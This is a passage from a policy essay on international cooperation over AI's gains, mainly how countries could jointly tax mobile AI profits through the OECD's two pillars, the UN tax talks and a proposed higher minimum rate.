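The failure at COVAX depended on scarcity, and only some AI is scarce. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but the newest closed models run on a limited supply of chips, which the largest customers reserve in advance. A poor country's health service that signs up late could get slow or rationed access when demand is high. Its contract should therefore guarantee a share of current capacity, like the 20% in the Pandemic Agreement, and not just a total amount by some future date. The shortage may not last long for any given level of ability.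 Vaccine makers went from shortage to surplus within a year, and the price of matching an older AI model has fallen even faster, so people who need only last year's model will mostly avoid the shortage.

An export halt like India's is easier to impose with AI. Vaccine doses already delivered to Ghana stayed there when India stopped exports, but a government can cut off access to a model that runs on servers in its own country overnight, even for existing users. The US did roughly that in June 2026. Buying from several countries would reduce the danger, as would an AI equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank. An independent body could hold a capable model and enough computers to run it, and serve any country that followed agreed safety rules but lost its access for political reasons. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, the model would need regular replacement.

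Nuclear energy, like AI, has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some work on making AI safer also makes it more capable, so even sharing safety research can conflict with keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. After an accident or attack involving shared AI, suppliers might tighten their rules, as nuclear exporters did after 1974, and recipients that had kept their commitments would lose out along with those that hadn't.

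The inspection half of the nuclear bargain would be harder to reproduce for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on a reactor, and a country needs a large, visible industry to make more. An AI model fits on a few hard drives, and stealing a copy leaves the original in place. Inspectors could more easily count advanced chips and monitor large data centres, so an AI version of the treaty could work for training new models but not for copies of existing ones. However, a supplier can offer AI as a service without handing over the model, and nuclear power has no good equivalent.

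The leading AI states could also do what the US did with the seabed and stay out of any treaty that would make them pay. Developing countries would then face the same choice as in 1994, between strong terms that don't bind the leaders and weaker ones that might. But they would have an advantage they lacked then, because AI companies already have hundreds of millions of customers outside the US and China, whereas nobody had to buy metal from the international seabed and there were no sales to tax. Governments that act together can set conditions for selling to those customers, whether or not the US and China sign a treaty.

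## Whether countries can tax mobile AI profits together

A government can tax AI companies only on profits it can reach, and companies can easily move AI profits abroad. A developer can transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the company for using the model. If the French branch earns €100 million and pays €90 million of it to that subsidiary, France can tax only €10 million, even though no engineers or computers have moved. Over a few years, the company can also shift physical operations by building its new data centres in the low-tax country. If one country alone taxes AI's owners heavily, it may therefore lose much of the income it meant to tax.

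### Why countries undercut each other

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have company profits of 100 and a tax rate of 30%, so each collects 30. A then cuts its rate to 20%, which draws in 60 of B's profits. A now collects 20% of 160, or 32, and B collects 30% of 40, or 12.

| Tax collected | B charges 30% | B charges 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 30%** | A 30, B 30 | A 12, B 32 |
| **A charges 20%** | A 32, B 12 | A 20, B 20 |

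Whatever B does, A collects more by cutting, and the same is true for B, so both cut and end up with 20 each. This is the same Prisoners' Dilemma as in the example of the two states and the common fund. When A cut first, it gained only 2, while B lost 18.

Small countries have more to gain from cutting their tax rates. A country with profits of only 5 collects 1.5 at a 30% rate. If it cuts the rate to 10% and draws in 60 from abroad, it collects 6.5, more than four times as much. Because it has so little domestic tax revenue to lose, it would cut its rate even if larger countries promised to cooperate.

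A minimum tax works without the small country's consent. Suppose the minimum is 30%, and any country may top up the tax on its own companies' foreign profits to that rate. The small country, A, still cuts its rate to 20%. A company from B that moves profits of 60 to A pays 12 to A and 6 to B, for a total of 18, the same as it would pay at home. It has no reason to move, so A collects 20 instead of 30. A is better off charging the full 30% itself than letting B collect the difference.

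The minimum rate matters a great deal. A 15% minimum would still have allowed A's cut to 20%. It would only have kept the two countries from going below 15%, the rate at which each collects 15.

### If a haven becomes too big to punish

Trammell and Patel want a coordinated tax on capital to limit inequality, but they also explain why automation could make such a tax harder to agree on. Their explanation concerns where the machines will be located, rather than accounting tricks.

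Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests all of it, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one in just over eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in an economy of robots that build robots, this takes about seven months.

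Equipment that wears out quickly speeds this up. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose about 30% of their value a year. If the investor stops replacing chips in the high-tax country, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after a year, even if the investor's total capital grows by only 5%. So this part of the argument already applies to AI hardware, without full automation.

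Their other reasons do depend on full automation. A company accepts high taxes in a country today partly because it needs the skilled workers who live there. An automated factory could be built in an empty desert, or perhaps in international waters or space, where no country has an obvious right to tax it.

Rich countries can punish tax havens now because most havens are small. In 2010 the US threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the US unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a haven full of robots might grow large enough to threaten anyone who tried to punish it. If it started with 1% of the world's capital and doubled it every year while everyone else's grew by 5% a year, it would have more capital than the rest of the world combined in just over seven years.

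Nothing like that is happening yet, and it may never happen. But if it did, governments would have only a few years in which they could still enforce an agreement, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

### What stays put

A more hopeful view is that governments have allowed tax competition and could stop it. Zucman (2023), in *Globalisation, taxation and inequality*, pointed to the automatic exchange of bank information, which began around 2017. A Swiss bank must now send the German tax authority a list of its German clients every year. Ten or fifteen years earlier, most people thought havens would never agree to this.

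Zucman acknowledges that the exchange leaves out many developing countries and covers bank accounts but not houses. Foreigners owned about $146 billion of property in Dubai in 2019. Zucman and his colleagues identified 227 Norwegian tax residents who owned property in Dubai, and only 66 had declared it for Norway's wealth tax. Powerful countries can evidently make havens cooperate, but some of the money then moves to whatever the rules don't cover.

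Countries can also act alone. Zucman suggests that France could keep taxing very rich people for ten or fifteen years after they leave, with a credit for tax paid in their new country. Sanders's bill would similarly keep applying to companies that move abroad.

Data centres are harder to move than bank accounts. They need huge amounts of electricity, a grid connection and chips that only a few suppliers can make. The US already restricts who can buy the best chips, and it could refuse to let a tax haven have them. That would be a much stronger threat than the one it made to Swiss banks, as long as nobody else makes chips as good. But American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf, a choice Trammell and Patel attribute to the region's oil. The threat would work less well against a rich energy exporter that the US wants as an ally than against a remote island.

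Customers are even harder to move. A hospital in Lyon won't relocate to save tax on its AI subscription, so France can tax the sale no matter where the seller keeps its profits. This is one attraction of the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood favour. But owners who reinvest their profits pay no consumption tax until they spend them, and they may spend them in another country. Trammell and Patel add that a flat consumption tax wouldn't stop ownership of capital from becoming completely concentrated, even if the revenue were paid back equally to everyone.

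Retaliation by the seller's government can also pressure a country into dropping a tax on sales to its customers, even though those customers stay put. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Canada's exporters needed the American market, and the government dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due.

### The OECD's two pillars

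The best test so far is the agreement that about 140 countries and territories reached in 2021 through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The first part of the agreement, Pillar One, would change which countries may tax the largest companies, and the second, Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax rate.

Under the old rules, a company could earn billions from customers in a country and owe it no profit tax if it had no offices there. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the US, which provides less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Pillar One would let countries tax a quarter of a company's profit above 10% of revenue, divided among them in proportion to the company's sales in each.

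Suppose an AI developer has sales of $100 billion and a profit of $40 billion. The old rules still apply to the first $10 billion of profit. The countries where its customers are can tax a quarter of the other $30 billion, or $7.5 billion. If France provides 10% of sales, it can tax $750 million. If Kenya provides 0.1%, it can tax $7.5 million, which at Kenya's 30% rate brings in $2.25 million. A developer that loses money, or makes a profit of less than 10% of its sales, would owe nothing under this rule.

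Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work.

Pillar Two got much further. It applies to companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and checks their tax rate separately in each country. If a subsidiary in a tax haven earns €1 billion and pays 5% tax, or €50 million, governments can collect another €100 million to bring the rate up to 15%. The haven can collect it first if it has passed its own top-up tax. Otherwise the parent company's home country collects it, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can.

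CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026) reports that more than 65 countries have begun to apply the agreement. Ireland, which for years attracted companies with a 12.5% rate, expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 (over €900 per resident) and about €3 billion a year in the longer run, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2 December 2026). Ireland's decision to collect this tax was predictable from the example of countries A and B, because a low-tax country has a strong reason to collect the difference if it knows that others will otherwise do so.

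Pillar Two also sends the extra tax first to the countries where companies book their profits. A country with many AI users but no AI companies gets very little from it. Only Pillar One, which stalled, would have helped such a country much.

Pillar Two also exempts some profit from the minimum tax each year, based on the value of a company's buildings and equipment. The exemption falls to 5% of that value by 2033. At that rate, a data centre with $10 billion of equipment could keep $500 million of profit a year outside the minimum tax. Governments wanted to stop companies from booking profits in places where they did nothing, but they still wanted to compete for real factories. If Trammell and Patel are right, competition for physical investment is the more dangerous kind, and the agreement permits it.

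The sums at stake today are large but not enormous. Windfall Trust cites an estimate, which Zucman helped to produce, that multinational companies shift about 40% of their profits to low-tax countries. The share of all corporate profits is lower. The OECD has estimated that this shifting costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year, and that the 15% minimum tax would raise an extra $155 billion to $190 billion a year. The OECD made the revenue estimate before the US got its exemption, and even the top of that range is only about $23 for each person in the world.

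### How American companies became exempt

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order declaring that the OECD deal had no force in the US. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the new rules to American companies. In June the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from two of the three ways of collecting the top-up, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes. The official reason for the exemption, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

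The OECD (2026) announced on 5 January that 147 countries and territories had accepted the change as part of a "side by side" arrangement. In principle, any country with suitable tax laws can qualify, but the accounting network RSM noted that only the US did at the time. The OECD's official business group welcomed the deal partly because it "averts potential retaliatory tax measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026).

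American tax rules set a minimum tax on a company's foreign profits, but they apply it to the company's average tax rate across countries. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a country that charges 25% and $1 billion in one that charges 5%. Its average rate is 15%, which is high enough that it owes no further American tax. Under the full Pillar Two rules, it would owe another $100 million on its profits in the second country.

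The exemption is only partial. The country where an American subsidiary earns its profits can still charge its own top-up tax, according to Mondaq. American companies presumably account for much of what Ireland expects to collect. But tax havens now have less reason to charge this tax. Before the exemption, if a haven didn't collect the 15%, another country would. Now no other country can demand the top-up from American companies, so a haven could again attract their profits by charging less.

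Most of the leading AI developers outside China are American, and the United States used its power to exempt its own companies from part of the minimum tax. The idea that a few powerful countries could impose such a tax on everyone else is still sound. The arrangement includes an evidence-based review of whether it gives some companies an unfair advantage, and US policy could also change. Clausing's *The future of US international corporate tax reform* proposes bringing US corporate taxes closer to what other countries are doing together.

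### The UN talks in Nairobi

Critics of the January deal think it shifted momentum for tax reform to the UN, according to the trade publication RegFollower. Governments there are negotiating a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one on services sold across borders and one on disputes. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that they opened their sixth round in Nairobi on 30 November and plan three more in 2027, before the texts go to the General Assembly that September. The US walked out of the talks in February 2025.

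The UN drafts keep the idea behind Pillar One. The United Nations' *Co-Lead’s Draft Framework Convention Template* (January 2026) would give every country where a company has a market the right to tax part of the company's income. The UN's July draft protocol on services applies that idea to automated digital services. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) lists cloud computing among them, and paid access to an AI model would presumably count too.

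A customer's country could tax the payment itself, up to a maximum that negotiators haven't set. The company could choose to pay tax on a reasonable share of its profits instead. The table compares this approach with Pillar One for a developer that sells $1 million of AI services in Kenya, using a hypothetical maximum of 5%.

| Tax owed to Kenya on $1 million of sales | Developer that keeps 40% of sales as profit | Developer that makes a loss |
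|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | $22,500 | $0 |
| UN draft, 5% of the payment | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| UN draft, if the company chooses to pay on profits | $120,000 | $0 |

The profitable developer would choose to pay 5% of its sales, and Kenya would collect more than twice as much as under Pillar One. The loss-making developer would choose the tax on profits and pay nothing. With these rates, any company whose profits were less than about 17% of its sales would also choose the tax on profits. Poor countries would therefore collect little while developers were losing money, but customers there would avoid a tax that developers might add to their prices.

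The research centre ICTD notes that the draft's limits would also cover the digital services taxes that some countries already charge, so a country with a high one might have to lower it. The draft also doesn't settle how the protocol would affect existing tax treaties, which cover over 80% of trade in services. Until it does, nobody can tell how much Kenya would gain.

The convention itself contains even less about havens. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, complained in September in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that the July draft lacked fair taxation of multinationals and any way to deal with countries that refuse to cooperate. The Center for Economic and Social Rights found in *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* that the revised draft of 16 November still left several of the most important questions open.

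At talks in Nairobi, countries disagreed over how the draft UN tax convention should address harmful tax practices, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a campaign group's running account of the talks. Under the draft, countries are asked to "explore" measures against these practices. African countries wanted to change the word to "adopt", which Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed. With either word, the draft wouldn't require any country to give up its existing harmful practices.

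A UN convention could still be useful if the countries that buy AI signed it and the countries that sell it did not. The signatories would share a common rate, so none would have to fear being the only one to charge the tax. Retaliating against a hundred countries would also cost the US more than retaliating against Canada did. But the convention couldn't make tax havens or the US top up any company's tax to a minimum rate.

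### A higher rate for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing AI's gains, proposes building on the OECD rules by raising the minimum tax rate for the most profitable multinationals above the ordinary rate in most countries, perhaps to 25%. It would also raise the share of profits that Pillar One moves to customers' countries from 25% to as much as 50%. Each country would still decide how to tax its smaller companies. The system would resemble an income tax with brackets, where a corner shop would pay 20% and a developer with profits of $100 billion would pay over 30%.

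Tax revenue can fall as income moves from workers to owners, because governments tax work more heavily than profits. In OECD countries, taxes make up about 35% of the cost of employing someone, while the average tax rate on company profits is about 20%.

Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum tax rate would raise at least $400 billion a year. It also cites an estimate that raising the minimum in the EU from 15% to 21% would increase revenue from about €80 billion to nearly €170 billion. A small increase can raise this much because companies owe only the difference between the minimum and the rate they already pay. A company that pays 10% would owe another 5 percentage points under a 15% minimum and 11 under a 21% minimum.

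The proposal would also make exemptions more valuable. A company that pays 5% in a haven saves 10 cents on each dollar of profit by escaping a 15% minimum, and 20 cents by escaping a 25% one. The US demanded an exemption at 15%, and at 25% it would have twice as much reason to demand one, as would every other country with a very profitable company to protect.

The Windfall Trust accepts that companies would try to avoid the top rate by splitting into smaller companies. Pillar Two already deals with part of that, because it counts a whole group's revenue together. A company would have to break up into businesses with separate owners, which few would want to do.

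Poor countries would gain little, despite the name "global". In the earlier example, doubling the Pillar One share would raise Kenya's revenue from $2.25 million to $4.5 million. Kenya would still collect little because the tax is based on its purchases and it buys little AI. For poor countries to gain much more, richer countries would have to hand over some of their own revenue, which the proposal doesn't require.

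The Windfall Trust admits that any tax expert who has worked on the OECD rules will be sceptical of its plan. It calls the plan a long-term strategy and hopes a crisis would make it possible, as the Second World War led to new financial institutions and COVID-19 led governments to send people money. But in the pandemic, governments were generous mainly to their own citizens, while COVAX waited for doses. A recession caused by AI might well lead each country to raise taxes on AI companies and be less willing to share the proceeds.

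The proposal is still a sensible direction for taxing rent, and its mechanism has worked in Ireland at a lower rate, but its steps are in the wrong order. A higher minimum tax would achieve little while the companies most likely to owe it are exempt from two of the three ways of collecting it, so countries should close the exemption before raising the rate.

### Signs that cooperation is holding

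The earliest evidence will come from the tax havens. If they keep charging American companies the 15% minimum now that other countries can't collect it in their place, the agreement is stronger than the exemption makes it look. If some havens repeal their top-up taxes, or quietly return the money as subsidies, undercutting has started again. Statistics on where multinationals book their profits should show which has happened a year or two later. If the share of profits shifted to havens fell from about 40% to below 25% by 2030, with American companies included, that would be hard to explain without cooperation.

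The OECD's review is a test of whether the other 146 members can still oppose the US. If it finds that American companies pay less than 15% tax in some countries and the members then narrow the exemption, that would show they can.

Taxes on customers' payments will have proved workable if a large market such as India or the EU can charge one on AI services and keep it for several years despite tariff threats. At the UN, the main indicator is the maximum rate in the services protocol. Ratification by several exporters of digital services would be much stronger evidence that countries can cooperate on that rate than ratification by importers alone.

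None of this would address Trammell and Patel's argument, in which a tax haven attracts the machines themselves rather than profits on paper. Testing that argument requires data on where companies build data centres. If they keep building where electricity is cheap and customers are near, governments have time to respond. If data centres start to gather in countries with no profit tax and no particular energy advantage, the minimum tax would need to cover the return on equipment that it now excludes, and to do so while those countries are still small.
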